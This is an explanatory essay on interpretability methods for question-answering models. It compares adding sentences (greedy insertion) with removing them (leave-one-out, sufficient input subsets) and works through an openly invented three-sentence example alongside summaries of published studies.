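# Adding sentences or removing them: two ways to find what a question-answering model relies on

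## The question, and one example to test the answers on

A question-answering model, as the term is used here, takes a passage and a question about it and returns an answer. Researchers call this task machine reading comprehension and have long used it to test how well a system draws conclusions from text. The task is also common in everyday use, as when a chatbot answers from a contract someone has pasted in or from pages a search tool has fetched. Such passages usually contain far more sentences than the answer requires, which raises the question of which ones the model relies on.

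Two families of methods try to identify the sentences a question-answering model relies on. An accumulative method starts with no sentences and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the sentence that most raises the probability of the answer. An erasure method starts with the full passage, removes sentences and measures how the answer changes. The two can give different results even on a three-sentence passage.

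The problem looks easy when one sentence states the answer outright. Early datasets accordingly treated explanation as the selection of a single supporting sentence, according to *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020). Multi-hop questions are harder because answering them means joining facts from two or more sentences. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to work out first that this is Thom Yorke, and then find his date of birth. The paper calls Yorke the bridge entity. A bridge sentence supplies such a link between the question and the sentence containing the answer.

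Their dataset, also named HotpotQA, contains 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The workers also marked the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. The dataset is still used with language models, for instance in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). One question asks for the earlier band of a musician who died shortly before his rock band, Mother Love Bone, released its album "Apple". The answer, Malfunkshun, is in one sentence, but the worker marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs as necessary.

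A question can look multi-hop without being so. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" mentions two bands, but the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it. Yang and colleagues gave this as an example of a question to avoid, yet they still collected 18,089 mostly single-hop questions, which they put in a separate part of the training data. We therefore have to check how many sentences a person needs to answer a question, and finding out how many a model used requires a different kind of check.

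### Faithful and plausible explanations

The crowd workers' marks record what a person would rely on. A model may reach the same answer another way, perhaps from a suggestive word in the question or a fact it picked up in training. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led the model to its output. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real grounds.

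A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words go with correct answers. But the highlights would never show what the model had relied on.

They conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement or sentences that people have marked as "correct". Such marks show what the model should have used. An explanation method also has to work on wrong answers, for which there may be no good sentences to mark. They want faithfulness graded rather than judged yes or no, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. No one has settled how to do the grading. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language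 Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Adding sentences and removing them are two such proxies.

### One number for every set of sentences

Both families of methods measure how probable the model finds one particular answer to a question when it sees only some of the passage. This is normally the answer that the model gives on the full passage, right or wrong. For any set S of sentences from the passage, the answer probability v(S) is the probability that the model assigns to this answer given the question and only the sentences in S. S can be empty, and v(∅) reflects what the wording of the question suggests and what the model retains from training.

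Each sentence is either in the set or out of it, so a passage of n sentences has 2^n possible sets, each with a value of v. Three sentences give 8 values, and the eight sentences about Mother Love Bone and Malfunkshun give 256. In one of the two standard HotpotQA tests, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs shuffled among eight others, which a retrieval program chose for their overlap with the question. With four sentences per paragraph, there would be 40 sentences and about 1.1 trillion values.

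Computing all trillion values is impractical, so a method has to pick a few. Greedy insertion, the other name for the accumulative method, computes v(∅), then v for each single sentence, then v for each pair that includes the best single sentence, and so on. Even if it continues until it has added every sentence, it needs at most 1 + n(n+1)/2 values, or 821 for 40 sentences. The simplest erasure method, leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time from the full passage and needs n + 1 values, or 41 here. An insertion run that stops after three of the 40 sentences computes none of the values that leave-one-out uses, which makes it less surprising that the two methods can disagree.

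### An invented example

The example below and its probabilities are invented. The question is "In which country was the director of *Halden* born?" *Halden* is a film. The passage has three sentences, few enough to show all eight values at once.

- Sentence a: "Halden was directed by Mara Lind."
- Sentence b: "Mara Lind was born in Norway."
- Sentence d: "Jon Ek was born in Sweden."

Sentence a is the bridge sentence, and sentence b holds the answer. Sentence d is a distractor, a sentence that suggests a different answer. The chosen answer is "Norway".

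| Sentences in the input | v, the probability of "Norway" |
|---|---|
| none | .20 |
| a | .20 |
| b | .85 |
| d | .10 |
| a, b | .95 |
| a, d | .15 |
| b, d | .50 |
| a, b, d (full passage) | .93 |

With no passage, .20 is a high probability for one country out of about two hundred, but Halden is also a town in Norway, so the title makes a Scandinavian country more likely. Sentence a doesn't change the probability, because it names the director but no country.

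Sentence b alone gives Norway a probability of .85, even though it doesn't connect Lind with the film, because the question asks for a country of birth and the input contains only one. A model that matches the wording of the question to the wording of the passage will answer Norway without establishing who directed *Halden*. The same shortcut explains the result for sentence d. When Ek's birth is the only one in the input, probability moves to Sweden and Norway drops to .10.

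Sentences a and b together complete the chain and raise the value to .95. With a and d, the passage identifies Lind as the director, so Ek's birthplace is irrelevant and an ideal reader would return to the empty passage's .20. The actual value is slightly lower, at .15, because Sweden is still the only country mentioned. Sentences b and d give two people and two countries but don't indicate who made the film, so .50 is about what one would expect. In the full passage, sentence a resolves that tie. The distractor then lowers the value by only .02 from the .95 that a and b reach without it.

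### Sufficiency and necessity

A set of sentences is sufficient if the model gives the answer when it receives only those sentences. A sentence is necessary if removing it from the full passage changes the answer or clearly lowers its probability. Neither property implies the other. If two keys each open the same door, either key is sufficient and neither is necessary. If a bank deposit box takes two keys at once, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. Because v changes by degrees, someone has to decide how high it must be for a set to count as sufficient and how large a drop counts as clear.

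DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting text, leave the threshold out and report the size of the drop. Write N for the full passage and R for the sentences that an explanation picks out. Their two measures are then:

comprehensiveness of R = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency of R = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is the loss when only the chosen sentences, R, are removed. A high score is good because it means the answer depended on them. Sufficiency is the loss when only the chosen sentences are kept. Here a low score is good, which is easy to get wrong. A perfectly sufficient set scores zero. When R is one sentence, comprehensiveness equals that sentence's leave-one-out score.

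Suppose a person marks a and b as the support for "Norway". Removing both leaves only the distractor, so comprehensiveness is .93 − .10 = .83. Keeping only those two gives a sufficiency score of .93 − .95 = −.02. The score is negative because the model is slightly more confident in "Norway" without the distractor. A negative comprehensiveness score would be stranger, since the model would then be more confident in its answer without the sentences that supposedly explain it.

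The measures also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative and ranked the words of each review by importance in several ways. One ranking used attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much each word feeds into the next stage of processing. Another used LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple formula to the results. The attention ranking was more plausible, scoring .417 for agreement with the words people had marked, against .280 for LIME. But it was less faithful by the deletion test. Deleting the top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more with LIME's ranking, which had an average comprehensiveness of .187, against .129 for attention and .058 for a random ranking. LIME and attention were nearly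 level on sufficiency.

How much we can trust that verdict depends on the test. DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Sun reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still common tests for highlighted text, but adds that deleting text may produce unusual inputs, remove useful context, or test only one kind of dependence.

### An older pair, and two meanings of "additive"

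Statisticians faced the same choice earlier, when selecting variables for a model. Forward selection starts with no variables and keeps adding the one that most improves the model, until further additions hardly help. Backward elimination starts with all the variables and keeps dropping the least useful one. When Aha and Bankert (1995) compared step-by-step selection methods in *A Comparative Evaluation of Sequential Feature Selection Algorithms*, these two were already the most frequently studied. Both avoid testing all 2^n subsets, but neither is certain to find the best one.

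Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, connect this older work with the explanation of language models. They group forward selection and backward elimination with leave-one-out because all three treat the model as a black box and query it on subsets. The statistician chooses variables once for all cases and trains a new model on each candidate subset, whereas someone explaining an answer selects again for every passage and leaves the model unchanged. The value .85 for sentence b therefore comes from a model that learned to read whole passages and was not retrained on single sentences.

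Adding and removing are also more closely related than their names suggest. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. In the *Halden* example, the first two choices are fixed, because we remove sentences by deleting them and measure the probability of "Norway". The summary is still open. One option is the drop when a single item is removed from the full set, v(N) − v(N without i). Another is the rise when a single item is added to the empty set, v(i) − v(∅), which Covert and colleagues describe as essentially the reverse. They class both as removal, which is reasonable because an accumulative method removes nearly everything before its first measurement. Showing the model sentence b alone, for example, means hiding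 a and d.

The direction of the search also does not determine its goal. One of the 26 is a method for images that searches for something sufficient, the smallest part of a picture that still gives the model's prediction a high probability. It does this by removing one region after another for as long as the probability stays high.

The word "additive" has two meanings in this area. In this dispute, a purely additive method only inserts sentences and never removes any from the full passage. An additive attribution gives every sentence a score, and the scores sum to the change in the model's output, v(N) − v(∅). For *Halden*, that is .93 − .20 = .73, divided among three sentences. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit, divides this total by averaging what each sentence contributes across all the orders in which the sentences could be added. It uses all eight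 values in the table, including those for the full passage with one sentence missing, so it is additive in the second sense but not the first.

The two meanings overlap if greedy insertion runs until every sentence is in. Its successive gains and losses then also sum to .73, since each step begins where the last one ended, but a sentence's share depends on when it was added. In practice, an insertion run usually stops much earlier and produces a set of sentences, without scores that must sum to a particular total.

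## The case for building up: sentences explain an answer if they are enough for it

Someone who doubts the answer "Norway" will want to know where it comes from, and the obvious reply is to point to a sentence in the passage. On the accumulative view, that sentence explains the answer if the model still answers "Norway" when given the question and only that sentence from the passage.

Such explanations are appealing partly because they are short. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, trained small language models to look up facts in a context of 32 blocks, each holding one fact. In a task where later facts replaced earlier ones, a test for blocks that preserved the answer on their own found 1.4 to 1.6 blocks on average. By contrast, it took 13 to 15 blocks to cover 90% of the attention weight at the point where the model answered.

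A short set is also easy to check. Anyone who can run the model can run it on the chosen sentences alone and see whether it gives the same answer. A person can read them and judge whether they support the answer, which is harder to do with forty small scores.

The search works for any answer, including one the model didn't give. A developer worried that the *Halden* passage might lead a model to answer "Sweden" can run the search with "Sweden" as the answer, and would presumably get sentence d, about Jon Ek. This helps with mistakes, where it is often useful to know what in the passage could have suggested the wrong answer.

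Building up also works better when a passage repeats a fact. If the passage stated Lind's birthplace twice, removing either statement would change little because the other would remain, but each alone would still bring "Norway" to about .85. Allchin tested this by planting copies of the block that held the answer. Hiding any one copy then no longer changed the answer, but the collection of blocks that were each enough for it remained. Models trained from different random starting points even agreed more on this collection as the number of copies grew. A single insertion run would report only one copy, so it would identify the fact but not show that the passage repeats it.

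### The greedy rule

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, applied the greedy rule to passages and questions. They call the question-answering model the judge, and the program that picks sentences for one particular answer an agent. If Eₜ is the set of sentences that the agent has chosen after t steps, starting from E₀ = ∅, each step of greedy insertion is:

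sₜ = the sentence s that maximises v(Eₜ₋₁ ∪ {s})

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ ∪ {sₜ}

Choosing T sentences from m this way takes about T × m calls to the model. Choosing three from 40 takes 120 calls, or 117 if the program skips sentences it has already chosen. Testing every possible set of three would take 9,880. However, the search never removes a sentence once it is chosen, so it may miss a better set that starts with a different sentence.

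In the *Halden* example, the probabilities at the first step are .20 for sentence a, .85 for b and .10 for d, so the search selects b, "Mara Lind was born in Norway." If the search stops as soon as the probability reaches .8, the explanation is sentence b alone, without the sentence that connects Lind to the film.

Perez and colleagues fixed the number of choices in advance instead of using such a threshold. With two choices, the second step adds a, because a and b together give .95 while b and d give .50. A third choice could add d, but that would lower the probability to .93. Their rule also lets an agent pick a sentence it already has, so the search would stay at .95. A threshold of .9 would also have added a. The explanation therefore depends on which stopping rule someone chooses, and the idea of sufficiency doesn't determine that choice.

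### Sentences chosen to convince

Perez and colleagues wanted to know whether sentences that convince a model also convince people. They used two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has formal written passages and four answer options per question, while DREAM has dialogues and three options. Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible, so an agent could look for sentences to support any of them. On SQuAD, a dataset with one answer per question, the agents had learned to convince the judge only of the correct answer.

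Some of the judges compared the words of the passage with those of the answer options. Others were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The best judge answered 69.4% of the RACE questions correctly when given the full passages, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 94.5%, so these results come from models far weaker than current ones.

There were two kinds of agent. A search agent followed the greedy rule exactly and queried the judge about every sentence. A learned agent was a BERT model that read the passage and predicted how the judge would respond to each sentence. Learned agents reused their first-step predictions for later choices. This made training faster, but it meant that they ranked each sentence by its effect on its own, without accounting for what the sentences already chosen had supplied.

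In the main experiment with people, each participant saw a question, its answer options and one sentence that an agent had picked to support one of the options. Agents picked sentences for every option, right or wrong, so without a sentence people chose the agent's option 25% of the time on RACE. With a sentence from the best learned agent, this rose to 42.0%, about the same as with sentences that human annotators had picked for the same purpose (41.6%).

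That average combines cases where the agent's option was right with cases where it was wrong. When the option was right, the sentence raised the share of people choosing it from 52.5% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share rose from 15.8% to 31.1%. The method can therefore find a persuasive sentence for a wrong answer, though most people still didn't choose that answer. People who had read none of the passage already got about half the questions right, so the 74.6% is not all due to the sentence.

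A second experiment showed people the sentences chosen by all the agents together, one per answer option. On RACE they read 3.3 sentences on average instead of 18.2, and answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, against 82.3% with the full passage. This is good evidence that a fifth of a passage can contain most of what a reader needs. It is weaker evidence for searching with a capable model, because the 73.2% came from agents that measured the similarity of words in the sentence and the answer option. With sentences from the agents that queried BERT, people scored 69.9% and 72.4%. With the sentences most similar to the question, chosen without using the answer options, they scored 69.7%. The experiment used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

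Short selections also helped the judges. Perez and colleagues trained a judge on passages of at most 12 sentences and tested it on passages of at least 27. The judge answered 44.1% of the questions correctly from the full passage and up to 50.2% from sentences chosen by competing agents. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so shortening the passage wasn't enough to produce the gain. Allchin found a similar effect in a newer model, Gemma-2-9B. When a text contained both outdated and current facts, the model chose the current one only 56% of the time, but at least 98% of the time when given only two selected facts.

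These results concern persuasion and accuracy. Perez and colleagues defined good evidence by what the judge would answer if it received only the chosen sentences. They did not claim to recover what the judge had used when it read the full passage, and they cited work on explaining what a specific model has learned as related research with similar methods. Their study supports the claim that people can check and use a sufficient set of sentences, but it does not settle whether that set is faithful to what the model used.

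### The Yueyang Tower

A search agent tries every sentence, so it finds the one that sways the judge most, whether or not that sentence is relevant to the answer. One RACE question is about a former name of Yueyang Tower, and the options are South Tower, Xianmei Tower, Sanzui Tower and Baling Tower. According to the passage, a general rebuilt the tower in 716 and named it South Tower. Xianmei and Sanzui appear only as the names of two nearby pavilions.

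Even so, each of the four search agents found a sentence that led the judge to choose its option. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences for Xianmei Tower and Sanzui Tower were not evidence for those answers. They call these sentences adversarial examples, inputs that sway a model in ways that make no sense to a person.

One of the two proposed remedies is to use learned agents, on the theory that a meaningless quirk of the judge is hard to predict, so an agent that has to predict the judge's behaviour will tend to miss it. The results on RACE fit this theory, as people chose the best learned agent's option 42.0% of the time, against 38.4% for a search agent that queried the same judge directly. On DREAM there was no such advantage (50.0% against 50.5%), perhaps because DREAM has 14 times less training data.

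The other remedy is to show the judge evidence for several answers at once, so that it can weigh a misleading sentence against a sound one. Perez and colleagues report that the judge answered the Yueyang question correctly when it saw all four chosen sentences. Their caption gives the correct option as B, Xianmei Tower, but this looks like a slip, since the passage supports option A, South Tower. If the judge did answer B, the example would count against the remedy.

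Both remedies make sense for finding good evidence, but they are less suited to explaining a model. If an irrelevant sentence makes the judge answer "Sanzui Tower", a faithful account of the judge's behaviour has to include that fact. A learned agent that overlooks the sentence gives people a more sensible explanation but leaves out this behaviour. Search is more faithful than the learned agent here, although it only shows what the sentence does alone, and the same sentence might have had no influence in the full passage.

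### The smallest set that keeps the prediction

Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, turned the idea into a method for explaining models. They worked with models that produce text word by word, and asked which earlier words account for the next one. Perez and colleagues had fixed the number of choices and looked for the highest probability. Vafa and colleagues fixed the prediction and looked for the smallest set:

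minimise the size of S, provided that the model's top prediction from S is the same as its top prediction from the full context

Their algorithm, greedy rationalization, approximates this by applying the greedy rule to words and stopping when the original prediction becomes the most probable one. Finding a set of 10 words in a context of 1,000 takes nearly 10,000 evaluations of the model, though the evaluations within each step can run in parallel.

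This stopping rule removes the arbitrary threshold. For *Halden*, sentence b would be enough, because no other answer can be more probable than one at .85. The rule can also stop when the top answer is only slightly ahead. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) adds a margin, requiring the top word to lead the second by at least .2. It looks for the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model correctly predicts the next word, and always builds backwards from the end. A fixed order takes less computation, but it has to include whatever lies between the useful parts. Applied to the sentences of *Halden*, it would start with d, reach a tie once it had both b and d, and end up with the whole passage.

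Vafa and colleagues also dealt with a problem that the greedy rule leaves open: a model may never have learned what to do with a context full of gaps. They ask that its probabilities for partial contexts be compatible with those for complete ones. Roughly, a prediction from partial text should be the average of the predictions from all the ways of filling in the rest, with likelier completions counting for more:

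v(S) = the sum, over every possible missing text R, of P(R given S and the question) × v(S with R)

Under this rule, sentence b alone should raise the probability of "Norway" only to the extent that Lind is likely to have directed *Halden*. Ordinary training on complete contexts doesn't guarantee this. Vafa and colleagues therefore briefly trained their models further on contexts with words randomly dropped, so that partial inputs became familiar.

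In tests on language modelling and machine translation, the method found smaller sufficient sets than the methods it was compared with, and its sets were closest to those people had marked in a new dataset. The first result mainly shows that the search works, since a method that looks directly for small sufficient sets should be good at finding them. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, agreement with people only shows that an explanation is plausible.

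Vafa and colleagues' tests of faithfulness are stronger evidence. In one, they joined two unrelated sentences and their translations, so there was no reason for the words of one translation to depend on the other pair. A method that picked words from the wrong pair had probably included words the model didn't need. Overall, greedy rationalization gave the most faithful sets.

The extra training has two limits as a defence of building up. It changes the model, so the explanation strictly applies to the retrained version, and someone who can reach a model only through a company's website can't retrain it. It also doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts. If training passages with a single birthplace nearly always give the birthplace of the person the question asks about, then .85 for sentence b may be a reasonable average. The model would have learned to handle the missing text but would still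 answer without knowing who made the film.

### Enough for the model, or enough for the question

Sentence b is enough for the model but would not satisfy a careful reader. "Sufficient" can mean enough for the reader or enough for the model, and two recent papers disagree on which meaning to use.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures sufficiency by the probability that a particular model answers correctly from the available evidence, estimated from repeated answers. Evidence can be sufficient without being complete, and the same evidence can be sufficient for one model but not another, because models differ in what they already know. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, whichever model reads them. The passages must contain everything needed to derive the answer, including the intermediate facts. Sentence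 b is sufficient for this model under the first definition but insufficient under the second.

The difference is large in practice. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested four methods on a dataset of made-up news, where answers had to come from the supplied passages. Each method judged the evidence from an answer that a model had generated with it. The methods ranked a complete set of evidence above an incomplete one between 50.3% and 52.0% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The model's answer was therefore almost no help in telling whether the evidence was complete.

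An accumulative method judges whether sentences are enough by the model's standard, which is the right one for explaining a model. A proof-like standard would include sentence a in the explanation whether or not the model had used it. But relying on the model's standard weakens the claim that people can check the result. A person can confirm that the model answers "Norway" when given b, but this doesn't show that b supports the answer. The mismatch can still be useful, since it shows that the model will answer without the link.

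*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) uses the model's standard to test the reasons language models give for their decisions. In one task, a model recommends a financial adviser for a client and names the client's features that mattered. The test keeps one feature, marks the other 17 as unknown, and runs the model three times. The feature's score is the share of valid responses that repeat the original recommendation. The list of advisers stays in place, so a high score means that the feature is enough given that list. The *Halden* values also take the question as given.

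### When the model sees only what was chosen

Most recent work that builds up a context concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool fetches documents and a language model answers from them. This work usually aims to give the model a better input. The main doubt about sufficiency is much weaker when the model receives only the chosen passages, because what matters then is what it can do with them.

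*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) scores each document by how much it raises a model's confidence in the correct answer. This is the same calculation as the first step of greedy insertion, v(document) − v(∅). In the *Halden* example, sentence a would score 0, b +.65 and d −.10. A positive score marks a document as helpful, and a negative one as misleading. According to the paper, a score near zero means that the document has nothing useful in it or that the model could already answer correctly without it. Sentence a fits neither description, because it helps only once b is present.

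*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) scores a document without using the correct answer, which isn't always available. It measures how much more confident a model becomes in its own answer when it has the document, counting only the words whose likelihood the document changes. Because the score doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, a distractor that made a model sure of "Sweden" could look as useful as the sentence that made it sure of "Norway".

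*OptiSet* (2026) compares whole sets. It generates several candidate sets of passages, each by first expanding and then refining a selection, and scores them by perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the correct answer. For an answer of N words or word pieces, with v(S) as the probability of the entire answer, the formula reduces to

perplexity of S = v(S)^(−1/N)

so a lower perplexity means a higher answer probability. If "Norway" is a single piece, sentence b scores 1/.85, or about 1.18, while a and b together score about 1.05. Comparing the two sets directly favours the complete chain, which a search that stopped at .8 would never have reached. The paper cautions that a good score may reflect what the model already knew, in which case the passages haven't helped.

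Passages can be added one at a time without running the answering model. *AdaGReS* (2025) follows the same greedy procedure but scores each candidate by its similarity to the question, minus a penalty for similarity to the text already chosen. It stops when no candidate has a positive score or the space runs out. Such a method might well pick sentence a first, because it shares the name *Halden* with the question. The result could be a good input, but the selection would explain nothing about the model, because the model wasn't used to make it.

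*From Ranking to Selection* (2025) is closer to the learned agents of Perez and colleagues (2019). It trains a language model to read all the candidate passages and select useful ones one at a time, stopping when the set should be enough. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the model can in principle learn to add a once it has chosen b. The 2019 agents could not learn this because they kept their first-step scores throughout.

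Allchin's work includes a search that comes nearer to an explanation. It first hides each block in turn to measure how much worse the answer gets. Then it adds blocks in order of that effect until the answer returns, and drops any that are unnecessary. The search is a hybrid, because removal determines the order in which it adds blocks. It also stopped early on questions that required a chain of three blocks, returning sets of only 1.4 to 1.6 blocks on average.

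Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) went further in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* by building the selection into the question-answering system. Their system, HUG, chooses a set of documents, then a set of sentences within each, and passes only those sentences to the part that writes the answer. It scores each set of sentences as a whole and limits how many sentences a set can contain. One of their example questions is about the premiere date of the second season of the series Emily Beecham is best known for. The answer requires four sentences from two documents, and the sentence with the date refers to the series only as "the show".

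HUG learned from questions and answers, with no supporting sentences marked. On four multi-hop datasets, it selected supporting sentences more accurately than earlier methods trained the same way, with a large improvement on bridge questions. The part that writes the answer receives no passage text except the chosen sentences, so it can't rely on the rest of the passage. But the part that chooses the sentences reads each selected document in full. It could work out an answer first and then choose sentences that fit it, and readers couldn't tell this from the sentences alone.

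## The case for removing: a sentence matters if the answer suffers without it

A chatbot that answers a question about a pasted contract has read the whole contract. Showing it only one clause tests how it would answer from a different, much shorter document. An erasure method instead starts with the full passage and the answer the model gave, then removes a sentence. If that makes the answer much less probable, the answer depended on that sentence in that passage.

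After a bad answer, people often want to know whether the model would still have given it without the page from an unreliable website, or without a line that someone planted to mislead it. Asking the model to cite its sources doesn't settle this. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that a citation names text that may support a statement, which is useful for checking it, but doesn't necessarily explain why the model produced it. Removing the text and running the model again tests whether the answer changes without it.

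### Leave-one-out on the *Halden* passage

Leave-one-out gives each sentence i of the full passage N the score

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

*Halden* takes four calls to the model, one for the full passage and one for each of the three removals. Given the full passage, the model assigns "Norway" a probability of .93. The last column below shows v(i) − v(∅), which greedy insertion measures at its first step.

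| Sentence | Probability of "Norway" without it | Leave-one-out score | Change when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (Lind directed *Halden*) | .50 | .43 | .00 |
| b (Lind was born in Norway) | .15 | .78 | +.65 |
| d (Ek was born in Sweden) | .95 | −.02 | −.10 |

Both methods put sentence b first, but they differ on the bridge sentence, a. Adding a alone has no effect, and an insertion run that stops at .8 never selects it. Leave-one-out gives it a score of .43, because without it the probability falls to .50, a tie between the two countries.

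Most of that .43 is due to the distractor. If the passage had contained only a and b, removing a would have lowered the probability from .95 to .85, a loss of .10. The sentence about Jon Ek made the sentence about Mara Lind more important because the passage the model was given mentioned both people, and a determined whose birthplace counted.

The negative score for d means that the model is slightly more confident in "Norway" without it. Insertion gives d a larger negative effect, −.10, which is the harm d does when it is the only sentence in the input. In the passage the model read, sentence a makes Ek irrelevant, so d does almost no harm. Someone investigating this answer can ignore d, but they couldn't have known that from the insertion score alone.

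Leave-one-out also needs no stopping rule, and a sentence's score doesn't depend on when a search reaches it. However, the scores are not shares of a total, since they add up to 1.19 and the whole passage raises the probability of "Norway" by only .73. Part of that increase requires both sentences a and b, so removing either one loses that part, and it is counted twice.

### Erasing words to find mistakes

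Recent work traces leave-one-out for text to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words, units inside a neural network, or single numbers from the lists that represent words, and measured the effect on the network's decisions.

Their score is relative. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so that a lower L is better, then

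importance of a word = (L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word

(The paper writes the subtraction in reverse, but its reported scores follow this order.) One of the paper's networks sorted sentences from movie reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. The word with the highest average importance was "masterpiece", at 104.

Li and colleagues scored the correct label, not the network's own answer, so a negative score identified a word that was pulling the network towards a mistake. One negative review read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and erasing "revelatory" gave a score of −.90, meaning that L fell by 90%. If the correct label had started with a probability of 10%, that fall would raise it to about 79%. The words "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy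 of the summer" also pulled the network towards the wrong label. Li and colleagues sorted these cases into patterns, including praise inside a concession and sentiment words that only describe the plot.

Another of their experiments shows that a trained network can rely heavily on something the task doesn't require. In one standard set of word representations, one of the 50 numbers dominated nearly every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the network, another number became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance didn't drop. Erasure measures the trained network's reliance, which is the right thing to measure when explaining a model, because the aim is to find out what that model uses and not what another model could manage with.

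Single removals can miss a phrase or a group of sentences, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the network's decision:

minimise the size of D, provided that the decision without D differs from the original decision

Testing every combination of deletions was impractical, so a second network learned by trial and error which words to delete. It earned a reward when its deletions changed the original network's decision, and the reward shrank as it deleted more words. A single hotel review might praise the location and complain about the rooms. On such reviews, the second network tended to pick out the phrases about whichever aspect the original network was rating. For *Halden*, the smallest set of sentences whose deletion changes the decision would be b alone, because a and d give no basis for choosing "Norway" over "Sweden".

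### Removing sentences until just enough remain

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, also start from the full input and take it apart piece by piece, but they want to end up with a set that is enough on its own. They call it a sufficient input subset. Applied to the sentences of a passage, the procedure is:

1. Remove the sentence whose loss lowers the answer probability least. Repeat until no sentences are left, and record the order.
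2. Put the sentences back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until v(S) reaches a chosen threshold.
3. Set this group aside and repeat the procedure on the other sentences, until they can no longer reach the threshold together.

With a threshold of .8 for *Halden*, removing d leaves .95, removing a leaves .50 and removing b leaves .15, so the procedure removes d first. Of the remaining two sentences, removing a leaves .85 and removing b leaves .20, so it removes a next and b last. In the second step, b alone gives .85, which is above the threshold, so the procedure stops. The explanation is sentence b, as it was for greedy insertion. With a threshold of .9, both methods return a and b.

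So a method can begin with the full passage and still leave out the bridge sentence. Leave-one-out reports a because it measures how much the answer suffers when a is missing. Greedy insertion and sufficient input subsets omit a because they only test whether b is enough, and it is for this model. What a method misses therefore depends on what it requires of the final set, as well as on whether it adds or removes sentences.

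The choice between adding and removing can still matter when sentences work only in combination. Carter and colleagues argue that removal handles such cases better, because it always tests a sentence together with the others that remain. In the example of the deposit box that takes two keys, a search that starts with nothing may pick up a useless object first, because neither key opens the box alone. If the search starts with everything instead, removing either key leaves the box locked, so it discards the useless objects and keeps both keys.

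Removal can take more computation than insertion. An insertion run can stop after two or three sentences, but removal has to take out every sentence before it can start adding them back. Finding one set therefore takes as many values as an insertion run that never stops early. Carter and colleagues considered stopping as soon as the probability fell below the threshold, but found that it could dip and then recover as they removed more of the input.

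Removing any single sentence from one of the resulting sets takes that set below the threshold, although a smaller set may exist elsewhere. Once all the sets are removed from the passage, the remaining sentences can't reach the threshold. In *Halden*, removing b leaves a and d at .15, so there is only one set. The procedure thus applies both criteria, because each set is sufficient by itself and the answer needs at least one sentence from the sets. If the passage had a second sentence giving Lind's birthplace, the procedure could return it as a second set.

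Carter and colleagues preferred sufficiency to a search for the smallest damaging removal, like that of Li and colleagues. They objected that such a search can produce odd artefacts that are hard to interpret, and that its selections, unlike their own sets, make sense only in relation to the rest of the input. A defender of erasure can accept the second point and regard it as a strength, because the model had the rest of the input when it answered. The two sides disagree about what an explanation is for. A set that makes sense on its own is easier to check, but a score that depends on the rest of the input is more informative about the answer in question.

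### Making leave-one-out cheap

One call per sentence is little for a short passage but a lot for a hundred pages and a large model. Liu and colleagues note that scoring every part of a long input can cost orders of magnitude more than producing the answer. Their system, AttriBoT, approximates leave-one-out with several shortcuts. It uses the drop in the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself:

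score of i = log v(N) − log v(N without i)

Using logarithms ranks the sentences in the same order for any one answer. The *Halden* scores become .62 for a, 1.82 for b and −.02 for d. Logarithms are convenient for long answers, whose probability is tiny because it is the product of the probabilities of all their words.

One shortcut speeds up the calculation without changing its result. Most language models process text from left to right, so their internal results for a word don't depend on anything after it. After removing the thirtieth of 40 sentences, a program can reuse the results for the first 29. When each sentence is removed in turn, this saves about half the work in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.

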